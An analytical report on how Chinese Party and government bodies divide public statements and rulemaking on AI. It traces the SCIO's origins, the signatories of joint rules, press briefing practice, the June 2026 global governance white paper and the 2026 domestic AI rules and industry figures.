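# Who speaks for China on artificial intelligence: the State Council Information Office and the ministries

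## The government bodies that speak on AI and the channels they use

Official Chinese statements on artificial intelligence (AI) come from several Communist Party and government bodies, which publish their own documents and deal with the press in different ways. The State Council Information Office (SCIO) publishes long policy statements called white papers and hosts press conferences in the name of the State Council, China's cabinet. It does not write AI rules or run AI programmes. That work belongs to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and data; the ministries of foreign affairs (MFA), industry and information technology (MIIT), science and technology (MOST) and commerce (MOFCOM); and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency. The State Council itself issues the largest plans, such as the 2017 plan for AI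 development and the 2025 "AI Plus" programme for spreading AI through the economy.

*Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Matt Sheehan's 2026 guide to the bureaucracy, places real political power with the Party, which works through commissions above the ministries and committees inside them. Most of these bodies nonetheless look like ordinary parts of a government. Chinese practice also allows one institution to belong to both the Party and the government and to carry a name for each, as the SCIO does.

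### The SCIO and the origin of the CAC

In 1990, after the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989, the Party revived a group for external propaganda, meaning publicity aimed at foreigners. The Central Committee created the SCIO in 1991 as the group's public name. In 1993 the group's staff became a standing Office of External Propaganda under the Central Committee, which kept the SCIO name in public. Sinopsis' *Xi’s centralisation of external propaganda* (2021), by Jichang Lulu, Filip Jirouš and Rachel Lee, gives the fullest English account of what followed. The office organised press conferences, wrote white papers, oversaw foreign-language publishers and guided online news, and at one point had nine numbered bureaus.

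The CAC grew out of two of them, the Fifth and the Ninth, which managed the internet. In 2011 they took an additional name, the State Internet Information Office, which soon had full-time staff. In February 2014 the Party made that office the secretariat of a new leading group on cybersecurity, and the office took its present English name. The leading group became a commission in 2018. In March 2014 the Central Committee abolished the Office of External Propaganda and moved what was left of it into the Central Propaganda Department, the Party body in charge of media and ideology. Since then the SCIO has been one of the names that department uses in public. The SCIO, which publishes the white papers, and the CAC, the main author of China's AI rules, therefore have a common origin, though the CAC now works for its own commission, under Xi Jinping's chief of staff, Cai Qi.

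The Party did not announce the 2014 merger at the time. Sinopsis inferred it from an official history of Central Committee bodies, a 2016 share prospectus that mentioned the "former" office, and officials' careers. Guo Weimin, for instance, ran the old office's First Bureau until its abolition and then moved directly to running the Propaganda Department's External News Bureau. Some reference works still describe an older arrangement. Hoover Institution's *Chinese Influence Operations Bureaucracy* pairs the SCIO with an External Propaganda Leading Group. A central group of nearly that name existed in 2009, and Sinopsis could not establish what became of it. But the personnel records for the SCIO itself are hard to explain without a merger.

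The office has lately had no director. Mo Gaoyi, who took the post in April 2024, became Party chief of Yunnan province on 24 October 2026, the state news agency Xinhua reported in *CPC Central Committee appoints Party chiefs for provinces of Hunan, Yunnan* (2026). The State Council formally removed him from the SCIO on 3 November (Xinhua, *China's State Council announces removal of officials*, 2026). A further list of appointments and removals on 27 November does not include a successor (Xinhua, *China's State Council appoints, removes officials*, 2026). The vacancy probably matters little for AI policy, since the content comes from elsewhere and the External News Bureau supplies the SCIO's spokespeople.

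### What each body issues

The division of labour below rests largely on Sheehan's guide.

| Body | Documents on AI | Who briefs the press | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCIO | White papers in Chinese and foreign languages, including one in June 2026 | An SCIO official hosts; officials from other bodies answer | Foreign governments, media and publics |
| CAC | Binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and labelling; technical standards through subordinate groups | Usually an unnamed "responsible official", in writing | Companies operating in China |
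| MFA | Diplomatic proposals and statements of position | Three named spokespeople; once a year the foreign minister | Foreign governments and media |
| MIIT | Industry standards and statistics; co-signs CAC rules | Ministry officials, often at SCIO press conferences | Manufacturers, software and telecoms firms |
| MOST | Research plans; ethics principles through expert committees | The minister and deputies, at SCIO or parliamentary events | Scientists and research funders |
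| NDRC | Plans for carrying out AI Plus; computing and data infrastructure | Its own spokespeople, and officials at SCIO press conferences | Ministries, local governments, investors |
| MOFCOM | Export-control notices; statements on trade talks | Its spokespeople, at a regular press conference | Exporters and trading partners |

A document's label can mislead readers about its official standing. Chinese research institutes also publish "white papers", but these do not have the standing of the SCIO's. Hipolito Calero compared five Chinese AI governance texts for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. One was a 2021 white paper on trustworthy AI, published by a think tank under MIIT and a research arm of the retailer JD. Another was a draft AI law from March 2024 that a group of scholars wrote as a suggestion. Neither text commits the government to anything, though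 both may influence later rules.

It can be just as hard for outsiders to tell who is responsible for AI within a ministry. At the MFA, the Department of Arms Control coordinates AI policy, and its head has the title of coordinator for AI affairs. But a general spokesperson answers reporters' questions about AI at the ministry's daily briefing.

### Reading the names on a joint document

Chinese AI rules usually carry the names of several bodies. According to *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023), the CAC writes a draft, often with help from scholars at think tanks attached to MIIT or MOST, and brings in other bodies as co-signatories when the text becomes final. Signing commits these bodies to the rules and increases the number of agencies that will enforce them. The April 2023 draft of the rules on generative AI carried only the CAC's name, while the final version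 that July carried seven names. The lead signatory, listed first, is therefore usually the body that wrote the text.

Lower places on the list are harder to interpret. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, treat signature order as a partial measure of bureaucratic influence, with consequences for budgets and careers. They cite the NDRC's place on the generative AI rules, second of the seven signatories, behind the CAC, as a sign of its rise.

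Protocol alone could explain why the NDRC is listed second. In the joint documents that Sheehan tabulates, the government departments listed after the CAC always follow the same order: science, industry, public security, market regulation. The State Council customarily lists its departments in this order, with the NDRC near the top. The NDRC's presence is better evidence than its position, because it had not signed the CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021 or on synthetic media in 2022.

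English summaries often omit the co-signatories. Calero's table, for example, credits the final generative AI rules only to the CAC. This makes it harder to judge whether ministries agreed, because a co-signature is one of the few public signs that a ministry accepted another's text.

### The NDRC's unannounced role as coordinator

The NDRC is usually thought to reconcile the positions of all these bodies. According to Sheehan, the leadership apparently gave it the task of coordinating AI policy across ministries after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The gap with the United States alarmed Chinese leaders, who had spent two years tightening control over technology companies and now wanted faster development.

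The leadership never made the NDRC's coordinating role formal or public. Sheehan has heard that one of the NDRC's vice-chairs leads a cross-government working group, but could not confirm it and does not know how well the coordination works. Singer and Sheehan had been more definite in 2025, when they described the NDRC as a central coordinator that challenged the CAC's dominance. Sheehan is an author of both accounts, so they do little to corroborate each other.

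The circumstantial evidence is fairly good. The NDRC openly leads the implementation of AI Plus and plays a large part in building the country's computing networks. People in China told Sheehan that the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions launched in 2025 as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, is also under the NDRC. The commission already had some experience with AI before 2023. Calero lists it as the first author of a three-year AI plan from May 2016, ahead of MOST, MIIT and the CAC.

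An outsider cannot tell from any of this what the NDRC does when two ministries disagree. If MIIT and the MFA use the same phrase in the same month, the NDRC or the Propaganda Department may have arranged it, or both ministries may have copied it from a State Council plan.

### Press conferences, briefings and written notices

The SCIO hosts and chairs its press conferences, and officials from the body concerned answer the questions. For example, China Daily's *Live* (2026) is a notice for an SCIO conference on 16 March at which Fu Linghui of the National Bureau of Statistics presented the economic figures and took questions. The SCIO also has influence over conferences that it does not host. The Propaganda Department uses the SCIO's name to run the spokesperson system for the whole government, and Sinopsis found that it regularly grades departments on how often they release news, how they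 handle sudden events and how well they shape public opinion. The same body therefore assesses the public statements of ministries that otherwise compete with one another.

The Foreign Ministry gives foreign reporters their most frequent chance to ask questions. Its index page, *Spokesperson's Remarks*, lists a regular press conference for every weekday from 13 to 20 July 2026 and names three spokespeople, Mao Ning, Lin Jian and Guo Jiakun. The ministry also issues written remarks, often as replies to questions. These can appear on days without a briefing; one on Britain's nationalisation of British Steel came out on a Saturday. The Commerce Ministry normally holds a regular press conference once a week and publishes written replies in between.

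Ministers who seldom face reporters do so mainly at the annual session of the National People's Congress, China's parliament, in March. In the "ministers' corridor" in the Great Hall of the People, they stop at a bank of microphones and take a few questions each. Foreign reporters may register for the session. gov.cn, the central government's website, counted more than 3,000 registered journalists in 2026, over 1,000 of them from Hong Kong, Macao, Taiwan and abroad. Foreign reporters do not get a proportionate share of the questions. At the opening press conference of the parallel advisory body in March 2026, the spokesperson took 12 questions, according to Global Times' *2026 China enters 'two sessions' time* (2026). Two came from foreign journalists, who asked about poverty reduction and economic opening.

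The CAC relies mainly on its website, where it posts the text of a rule with an explanation by an unnamed official, and state media then repeat both. In January 2026 the CAC and seven other bodies issued a measure on online material that may harm minors, including a provision on risks from generative AI. Xinhua (2026) attributed the reasoning to a "responsible official" of the CAC. People abroad can read these notices, but there is no way to ask follow-up questions, which is a drawback because the CAC writes most of the binding rules.

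### How officials choose questions, and who gets in

Most of what outsiders know about how questions are selected concerns the press conference that the premier, China's head of government, gave at the end of the parliamentary session every year from 1993 to 2023. Reporters had to submit all questions in advance, according to Global Voices' *Speculations gone wild as China canceled the premier's annual press conference* (2024). Adweek's *Another Year, Another Staged China Prime Minister Press Conference* quotes Andrew Jacobs of the *New York Times*, who described foreign reporters negotiating with MFA officials over permissible topics and then over wording. Laurie Chen of the *South China Morning Post* attended one under Premier Li Keqiang and noticed that the foreign journalists in the next seats never raised their hands. *Chinese Premier’s Press Conference* (2016), a study in the *International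 Journal of Communication*, describes choosing journalists who would follow the script as one way officials managed impressions.

These accounts agree, but they describe the most prominent live broadcast of the political year. A weekday briefing at the MFA, with a few dozen regular correspondents in the room, may well be less tightly scripted. The premier's answers could still be informative even when scripted. In 2020 Li Keqiang disclosed at the event that some 600 million Chinese had a monthly income of about 1,000 yuan, a figure that caused controversy in the year Xi had promised to end absolute poverty.

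Lou Qinjian, the parliament's spokesperson, announced on 4 March 2024 that the premier's annual news conference would end. The Los Angeles Times' *China in a surprise announcement says it is eliminating annual news conference* (2024) reported that Lou promised reporters more chances to question ministers and delegates instead. Barring special circumstances, the premier would not hold one for the rest of the parliament's term, which ends in 2027 according to Macau Daily Times. Ministers are a poor substitute on a subject like AI, because each answers for one portfolio, while a premier could speak for the regulator, the planners and the trade ministry together. The foreign minister still holds a long annual press conference, but it focuses on diplomacy. The Star's *Five key insights from the Foreign Minister's press conference* (2026) counted 21 questions from Chinese and international media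 in 90 minutes in March 2026.

Access also depends on a reporter's standing with the authorities. In April 2026 the Foreign Correspondents' Club of China (FCCC) complained that correspondents had been detained, had their visas revoked and been excluded from official events after publishing reports the government disliked. The statement (FCCC, 2026) named no cases because many of those affected feared retaliation. Beijing Review (2026), a state magazine, instead attributes journalists' success in getting seats to preparation, language skills and persistence. Both explanations could be true of different people, but only the FCCC's explains why some correspondents lose access they already had.

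Unofficial sources are also becoming less available. In FCCC's *Media Freedoms Report 2025* (2026), a survey of 89 correspondents in February and March 2026, 77% reported that sources had declined interviews because they were not permitted to speak to foreign media. Almost half said that new topics, including emerging technologies, had become more sensitive over the past year. The respondents chose to take part, so the percentages may overstate the problem. Still, foreign reporting on Chinese AI policy probably relies more on official texts and briefings as a result, and on comparisons between them.

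### Three questions to put to official statements

Whether the various bodies agree is something to check case by case, and three questions make the comparison manageable.

1. *Do they give the same facts?* Dates, figures, membership lists and accounts of who met whom are the easiest things to compare. A mismatch may mean disagreement, but it may also mean that one body published later or counted something else.

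2. *Do they use the same terms?* Here translation gets in the way. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security", so one phrase can turn into two in English, and an apparent difference between ministries may be the work of their translators.

3. *Do they rank development and safety in the same order?* Nearly every Chinese document on AI endorses both, so the mention of each reveals little. More telling is which of them sets the limits on the other. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan gave one analysis a title that Singer and Sheehan translate as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", and an official who takes that view can put development first while speaking entirely in the language of safety.

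## China's international AI proposals and the June 2026 white paper

On the morning of 17 June 2026 the State Council Information Office published *More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (2026), a white paper on the reform of international institutions, and held a press conference about it. Only a small part of the paper is about AI, but the foreign minister and a deputy head of the NDRC both spoke about AI that morning. By 17 July the MFA, the NDRC and MIIT had all made further statements on AI in Shanghai. The statements share much of their wording, which could have more than one explanation.

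The white paper mainly promotes the Global Governance Initiative, Xi Jinping's September 2025 proposal for reforming the international system around the United Nations. This initiative is easy to confuse with the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles on AI alone that Xi announced in October 2023. The SCIO wanted a wide foreign readership, and Xinhua's *China calls for unity, confidence, action to improve global governance* (2026) reports that the paper was published in eight languages.

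### What the white paper contains on AI

Most references to AI are short. The opening part lists the misuse of AI among new security risks and names AI, cyberspace and outer space as fields where international governance has gaps. A passage on international law adds that AI governance should "guard the red line of security and ethics". Near the end, AI appears among the areas that most urgently need better governance, along with climate change, trade and international financial reform.

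The longest passage lists China's proposals. It starts with the 2023 Initiative and its "people-centered" and "AI-for-good" approach, then declares support for a central UN role and for helping developing countries close the "AI divide". Next, it cites a UN General Assembly resolution that China promoted on building AI capacity, a Chinese action plan on the same subject, and a group of friendly countries that supports such work. It gives half a sentence to the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an international body that China wants to found. The passage ends with military AI, saying that weapons should stay under human control and that countries should avoid an arms race.

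The AI passage gives no sums of money, deadlines or numbers of participating countries, although the white paper gives many figures elsewhere, such as the size of China's main development fund ($4 billion) and the number of countries that founded a new mediation organisation in Hong Kong (33). Chatham House's *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026) describes the whole document as a balancing act between global ambitions and financial restraint, and the AI passage fits that description well.

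### Who answered for it

Mo Gaoyi, then director of the SCIO, chaired the press conference. According to Xinhua's live page, *国新办举行《构建更加公正合理的全球治理体系：中国的理念、倡议与行动》白皮书新闻发布会* (2026), the panel consisted of Foreign Minister Wang Yi, Vice Foreign Minister Miao Deyu, NDRC deputy head Zhou Haibing, and deputy heads of the Party's International Department and the foreign aid agency. It included no one from the CAC, MIIT or MOST. Sri Lanka's Hiru News, in *China unveils white paper on global governance*, called the event a "rare news conference" and a display of coordination between agencies.

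According to Xinhua's *重磅白皮书展现改革完善全球治理的大国担当* (2026), the deputies spoke on different subjects: the aid official on poverty reduction, the Party official on dialogue between civilisations, and Miao on developing countries. Zhou answered the question on AI governance. This is a little surprising, because the question was about diplomacy and two foreign ministry officials were on the panel, but it fits the NDRC's reported role as coordinator of AI policy. It is weak evidence for that role because Zhou was also the only panellist from a body that runs AI programmes.

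Photo captions on the live page name six outlets that asked questions: the state broadcaster CCTV, *China Daily*, Hong Kong's Ta Kung Wen Wei, the American channel CNBC, an Ethiopian broadcaster and a Pakistani newspaper. Half of these outlets were foreign, a larger share than at the advisory body's press conference in March, but only CNBC was Western. The captions do not show which outlet asked which question, so any of the six could have asked the one about AI.

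Wang's main announcement on AI was that China was speeding up preparations for WAICO and that anyone could join. He also named the governance of emerging fields, including AI, as one of four priorities for the year, according to Sun and Wu's (2026) summary for Xinhua, *王毅：实干为要，推动全球治理倡议走深走实*.

Zhou went into more detail, which Liu (2026) reports most fully in *中国政府发布白皮书，推动人工智能全球治理*, an article in the newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*. Zhou began with the 2023 Initiative and China's support for the UN as the "main channel" of AI governance, and moved on to the General Assembly resolution and training for developing countries. He then said that China was developing an open-source ecosystem, in which developers publish AI models and tools for others to use and adapt, and that it rejected closed development and technological monopoly. He also mentioned cooperation through the Shanghai Cooperation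 Organization and BRICS, two groupings in which China is a leading member, and promised to "explore" cooperation with other countries on regulating AI.

Zhou's closing remarks also show the problem of translating *anquan*. In Xinhua's English report, *China to host 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai in July* (2026), he promises to coordinate development and "security" and, in the next sentence, to guard against AI "safety" risks. In Chinese, he used *anquan* both times.

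Readers abroad could easily have missed most of what Zhou said. The SCIO's English account, *China outlines next steps for advancing Global Governance Initiative* (China SCIO, 2026), which it distributed through a press-release service, attributes the AI policy to Wang. It mentions Zhou only as the official who announced the date of a conference, and it omits open source and regulatory cooperation. *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body* (Zhao, 2026), published in English by *China Daily*, gives a fuller version that includes the remarks on open source.

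At the MFA's regular briefing that day, CCTV asked what message the white paper was meant to convey. The spokesperson Lin Jian replied largely by relaying Wang's remarks, including the line on WAICO. The transcript, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on June 17, 2026* (2026), is a useful record of the official English wording, but it adds no independent confirmation because Lin was quoting his own minister.

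### Where the proposals came from

The Global AI Governance Initiative is the oldest of these texts and the source of much of the later vocabulary. A copy on the Shanghai Municipal Development and Reform Commission's website, *全球人工智能治理倡议* (2023), is dated 20 October 2023. The Initiative calls on countries to give equal weight to development and security, and on those that supply AI products abroad to respect the laws and sovereignty of the countries they sell to. It also says nobody should use an advantage in AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's politics, a demand that the white paper's main AI passage omits. That passage keeps the Initiative's call for a prudent and responsible approach to military AI, but the English version addresses all countries alike, whereas the 2023 text addresses all countries and "especially" the major ones.

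No ministry presents itself as the Initiative's author. The MFA credits it to Xi, and China sent the text to a UN commission on science and technology in November 2025 as a national submission, headed "Contribution by China" (China, 2025). The drafting history is probably more mixed than either attribution suggests. Sheehan traces some of the Initiative's language to ethics and governance principles that MOST's expert committees had released years earlier. A MOST vice-minister represented China at the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain in 2023, and a vice premier who oversees MIIT did so at the Paris summit in 2025. MOST had nobody on the SCIO's panel in 2026, so by then other bodies were presenting a policy it had helped to word.

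The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* followed on 26 July 2025. Its nominal publisher is the World AI Conference, which China holds in Shanghai each July together with a high-level meeting on AI governance. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs posted the full text online late that evening. The plan describes AI as an "international public good", a phrase Chinese officials have since also applied to their own proposals. Issuing the plan through a conference lets China present it as something broader than a national policy paper, but it also obscures which ministry drafted it.

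### WAICO

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO at the same conference, with Shanghai as the provisional choice for its headquarters. Xi repeated the proposal on 1 November 2025 at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in South Korea. He wanted the organisation to work on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, according to the chronology in Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). WAICO was still in preparation in June 2026.

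Wang invited all parties to join the proposed AI organisation, but the reports of his remarks name no country that had agreed to. The white paper says only that China has proposed the organisation, though it gives the mediation body's signing date, founding members and first day of operation. Lin and the white paper both cite support from nearly 160 countries and international organisations, and a "group of friends" of more than 60 countries. Those figures are for the Global Governance Initiative as a whole and do not show how many governments would join an AI organisation, pay for it or accept its standards.

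The NDRC returned to the subject of international cooperation on 3 November 2026, at its own press conference on new sources of economic growth. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of its department for innovation and high technology, said that several AI safety incidents had occurred around the world that year and that a Chinese model had helped respond to one of them. He concluded that no company, industry or country could deal with the problem alone. According to Sina's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对，共研安全治理标准* (2026), he proposed coordinating regulatory frameworks, developing safety standards jointly, and sharing warnings about vulnerabilities and other risks.

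This is much more concrete than Zhou's June promise to explore regulatory cooperation. An international AI organisation might also work on shared standards and alerts, but in the Sina report Wang Ruomeng calls for cooperation "within multilateral frameworks", and the report does not mention WAICO. He may have had no reason to bring it up in an answer about incidents, but it is unclear whether the NDRC expects WAICO to do this work or would prefer the UN or direct contacts between regulators.

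### Two plans on one day in Shanghai

Ten days before the 2026 World AI Conference (17 to 20 July), Sun Xiaobo, the MFA's Coordinator for AI Affairs, answered questions at a press conference in Shanghai. The ministry usually relies on general spokespeople, so his appearance was a small exception. The ministry's summary, *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026), reproduces none of the questions. In it Sun credits the 2023 Initiative to Xi, mentions the 2025 Action Plan, and stresses help for developing countries. The summary does not mention WAICO, to which Wang had given prominence three weeks earlier, but Sun may well have discussed it, since the summary is only a paragraph long.

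Xi gave the keynote speech on 17 July, and two action plans came out the same day. The NDRC and other departments jointly issued one on international AI cooperation. China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that it covers eight areas, including data, computing power, open-source development and training. The other plan, on AI ethics, came out under the "joint guidance" of MIIT and unnamed "relevant parties". Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) reports that it calls for countries to apply ethical governance throughout an AI system's life and match precautions to the level of risk. "Guidance" is looser than "issued" and leaves unclear whether MIIT wrote the plan or sponsored someone else's.

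The table sets both plans beside the white paper and Zhou's answer in June.

| | White paper | Zhou's answer | NDRC-led plan | MIIT-guided plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the UN | A "central role" in AI governance | The "main channel" of AI governance | Not mentioned in China Daily's summary | Works within the UN's Pact for the Future and its annex on digital policy |
| Open source | Absent from the AI passages | An open-source ecosystem; no closed development or monopolies | International open-source communities | Open-source release of tools for explaining AI decisions, protecting privacy and reducing bias |
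| Developing countries | Assistance to close the "AI divide"; workshops | Regular training to fill gaps in technology, talent and governance | Support for digital and AI skills; cooperation under AI Plus | More accessible training in governance |

The four documents agree most closely on developing countries, where all of them promise to build capacity. They differ mainly in whether the training is about using AI or governing it. The choice between "central role" and "main channel" to describe the UN probably reflects little difference in commitment, because the English white paper uses both phrases for neighbouring subjects. It gives the UN a "central role" in AI and calls it the "main channel" for cyberspace and digital governance.

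The clearest difference is over open source. The NDRC treats it as a way to spread technology and build international communities of developers, which suits an agency in charge of getting AI into wider use. It also suits Chinese companies. In August, *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026) described China's Kimi K3 as the world's largest open-source model. The plan that MIIT guided applies open source more narrowly, to technologies that make AI easier to inspect or less likely to do harm. These positions are compatible, but a government could adopt either one without the other. For example, it could encourage the free exchange of privacy tools and still restrict the release of its most powerful models.

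### Central drafting or borrowed phrases

The shared wording could come from a central office that drafted or cleared the texts, or from Xi's published speeches and initiatives, which any official can quote without consulting another ministry.

Zhou's answer reuses wording from earlier texts, as a comparison of the Chinese shows. Near the start he said that AI governance concerns the fate of all humanity and is a task every country shares, a sentence that appears character for character in the first paragraph of the 2023 Initiative. His closing wish for AI that is beneficial, safe and fair matches Xi's words at APEC in 2025. The phrases "people-centered" and "AI for good" also go back to the Initiative. Global Times' *Facing the questions of the AI era, the world looks to China* (2026) reports that Xi used close variants in his July keynote. The NDRC used them the same day to describe ten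 case studies it published alongside its plan. MIIT's phrase about "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits" appears in Chinese in the Initiative and many times in the white paper. None of this required a central drafter in 2026, since the words had been public for months or years.

There are also signs of joint preparation. Zhou covered the Initiative, the UN, the General Assembly resolution and the capacity-building plan in the same order as the white paper's AI passage, so he was presumably speaking from the white paper or from a brief that followed it. That is to be expected at a press conference launching the document, and it shows little about how ministries wrote their plans for July.

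Statements from before the launch are harder to interpret. On 5 June the MFA spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI should not become an arena of confrontation (Xinhua, *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation*, 2026). The white paper, released twelve days later, warned against letting new domains become "arenas of rivalry". On 15 June China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting on military AI that Xi's Global Governance Initiative offered guidance for governing the technology (Fudan University, 2026). The MFA probably contributed to the white paper, so its officials could have drawn on a draft, but they could equally have been using the ministry's normal language, which then went into the white paper.

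Borrowing explains the differences better than central drafting does. If one office had written everything, open source would probably have appeared in the white paper as well as in Zhou's answer and the July plans, although the white paper may have left it out for space, since it covers the whole international system in 45 pages. The documents share the same slogans, but their practical measures follow each ministry's own work. The shared release date suggests that someone coordinated the timing, but the conference was an obvious occasion for announcements, and organisers can schedule two documents for the same morning without editing either.

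Agencies can also agree on slogans and still be rivals. The best example is the creation of China's AI safety body, as Sheehan describes it. In 2024 the United States was preparing to host the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies that test advanced models. Foreign contacts told China that it would need its own institute even to be considered for an invitation. Chinese specialists who cared about safety pressed the government to create one. Sheehan was told that parts of the bureaucracy competed for control of it through the late summer and autumn.

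They settled on an association of existing organisations, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which debuted at the Paris summit in 2025. Members include the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, a research academy under MIIT. CnAISDA reportedly sits under the NDRC but is not formally part of the government. Its members do important work on testing and policy, but Sheehan could not tell whether the association has any power beyond theirs.

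The account rests on private conversations, and the compromise could have had other causes, such as reluctance to pay for a new institute. If the account is right, the agencies were competing for control of an institution in a year when all of them could easily endorse the 2023 Initiative. The plans of July 2026 could lead to similar competition, because the NDRC and MIIT now each have a programme for training developing countries in AI, and the published summaries do not cover how the two will divide the work.

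## AI rules, industry figures and risk warnings at home

Inside China, the CAC announces AI rules and registrations in written notices, while MIIT gives growth figures at press conferences hosted by the SCIO. MOST led much of the country's early AI policy but now has a smaller public role. The CAC, MIIT and MOST have all addressed the risk of people losing control of AI. Their wording differs enough to suggest disagreement, though there are simpler explanations.

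### The CAC's registration notices

The CAC requires companies to register generative AI services and test the models before release. On 20 November 2026, it announced that 133 more services had completed registration in September and October. The total reached 1,245 by 31 October, according to 央视网's *国家网信办：9—10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), a report on the state broadcaster's website. Three of the new services run on mobile phones, and one offers human-like interaction.

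An app that only calls a model already on the register goes through a lighter procedure at the CAC's local offices. These offices logged 224 such apps in the same two months, bringing the total to 955. Adding the two totals would overstate the number of Chinese models, since many apps can use the same model. The report does not include the number of failed applications, so the totals show how far registration has spread but not how strict it is.

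Local offices sometimes provide more detail and a named official. In October Xinhua's website carried a *Science and Technology Daily* article that quoted Li Degang, spokesperson of Beijing's internet information office. The article reported that Beijing had 259 registered models and 195 logged products, about a fifth of each national total. It also reported that, in a campaign against misuse of AI apps, the city had dealt with 2,337 accounts and 57 apps that broke the rules.

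The other officials in the article spoke only about their own departments' work. An official from the city's planning commission promised testing facilities for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks somewhat independently), and one from the economy and information technology bureau offered subsidies of up to 30 million yuan. An official from the science commission described a tool that writes literature reviews. National bodies divide the subject in a similar way.

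### Two joint documents with different leaders

Eight government bodies signed MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), which is dated 25 December 2025 and was posted online on 7 January. MIIT is listed first, followed by the CAC, the NDRC, the education and commerce ministries, the agency that supervises state-owned companies, the market regulator and the National Data Administration. The targets for 2027 include 1,000 advanced industrial agents, 100 high-quality industrial datasets and the deep use of three to five general-purpose models in manufacturing.

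On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued guidelines on AI agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), a summary on the central government's English website, lists the three bodies in that order. All three had also signed the manufacturing document, but MIIT came first there. As usual, only first place is very informative. The CAC may precede the NDRC in the manufacturing document because it signed under its Party name, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission.

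Only one of the four areas of measures in the CAC-led guidelines is about safety. The others cover technical foundations, 19 suggested uses and support for the industry. In Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an unnamed official presents the guidelines as a way of carrying out AI Plus and cites that programme's target of more than 70% adoption of smart devices, agents and similar applications by 2027. The regulator is thus working towards an adoption target that the State Council set.

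MIIT's document includes plans that a regulator might have proposed. It calls for a system that sorts agents into categories and grades, and for work on registering agents, checking their identity and managing their access. A document's lead signatory indicates which ministry's problem it starts from (factories in one case, a new kind of product in the other), but is a poor guide to how much of the document concerns safety.

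### MOST's smaller role

The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) signed neither document. This would have been surprising a few years earlier, since Sheehan thinks the ministry probably led the drafting of the State Council's 2017 AI plan and says it definitely led the plan's implementation. After the plan, the ministry's expert committees issued ethics principles.

MOST's role changed in 2023, when the Party revived its Central Science and Technology Commission and placed the commission's office in the ministry. Ding Xuexiang, one of the Party's top leaders, chairs the commission, and the science minister, Yin Hejun, runs the office. MOST gave up some lesser duties, such as agricultural research, to concentrate on strategy, funding and reform of the research system. People in China told Sheehan that it is now meant to resemble the White House's science policy office. It has therefore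 become less visible as a maker of AI rules, but it may have gained access to the leadership, which outsiders cannot easily observe.

China sent a MOST vice-minister to the 2023 British summit and a vice premier to the Paris one. Sending a more senior envoy to Paris would have made sense even without MOST's decline. Chinese leaders believed that Britain had invited them at the last minute, whereas France sent an early invitation at leader level. The Paris summit also had a different emphasis.

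The rules on ethics review are better evidence. MOST led the early push to make ethics reviews compulsory in sensitive fields, including AI, but MIIT led the ten agencies behind the AI rules that came out on 3 April 2026. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* includes a full translation. Universities, companies and other bodies whose AI work may pose ethical risks must set up ethics committees. These normally have 30 days to approve a project, ask for changes or reject it. Committees consider each project's benefits, fairness, transparency, record-keeping and privacy, and whether users can control the system. Projects on a high-risk list also need a second review by experts whom the authorities organise, and then follow-up checks, generally at least every six months.

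MOST still draws up the high-risk list jointly with MIIT, but MIIT speaks publicly for the system. At an SCIO press conference on 26 August, MIIT vice-minister Xin Guobin said that several cities were trying out ethics review and related services, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026).

MOST's public statements are mainly about research. In the ministers' corridor on 5 March 2026, Yin spoke about major national research projects, a leading role for companies in innovation, and turning results into products, according to 环球网, the *Global Times*' Chinese news site. The industry minister, Li Lecheng, gave the figures on AI at the same event.

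### MIIT's figures

MIIT focused heavily on the economy at the SCIO's press conferences of 21 January, 20 July and 26 August 2026. In January the vice-minister Zhang Yunming appeared with two ministry spokespeople, Tao Qing and Xie Cun, according to *2025年工业和信息化发展成效显著* (2026) in 中国电子报, an electronics industry newspaper. The chief engineer, Wang Weiming, took Zhang's place in July. The newspaper's record of the July event (中国电子报, 2026) prints eight questions on subjects such as software, telecoms and computing power, but none about AI safety. The closest to a question about risk came in January, when Zhang answered concerns about jobs by saying that restructuring did not mean jobs would disappear, as China Daily reported.

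Zhang also said in January that China had more than 6,000 AI companies and that the core AI industry was "expected to exceed" 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025. In March, Li Lecheng said the industry had exceeded 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025 and put the number of companies at over 6,200, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026).

The same two numbers appear in Xinhua's report on a State Council meeting on AI on 29 June. They are in a background paragraph with no source, so it is unclear whether anyone presented them at the meeting. In July, 中国电子报 repeated them in its coverage of a meeting of Asia-Pacific digital ministers and added the words "according to calculations", which identify the 1.2 trillion as an estimate. The numbers' four appearances in seven months probably all go back to one MIIT calculation, so they are weak evidence of broad agreement.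 None of these reports defines the "core" industry.

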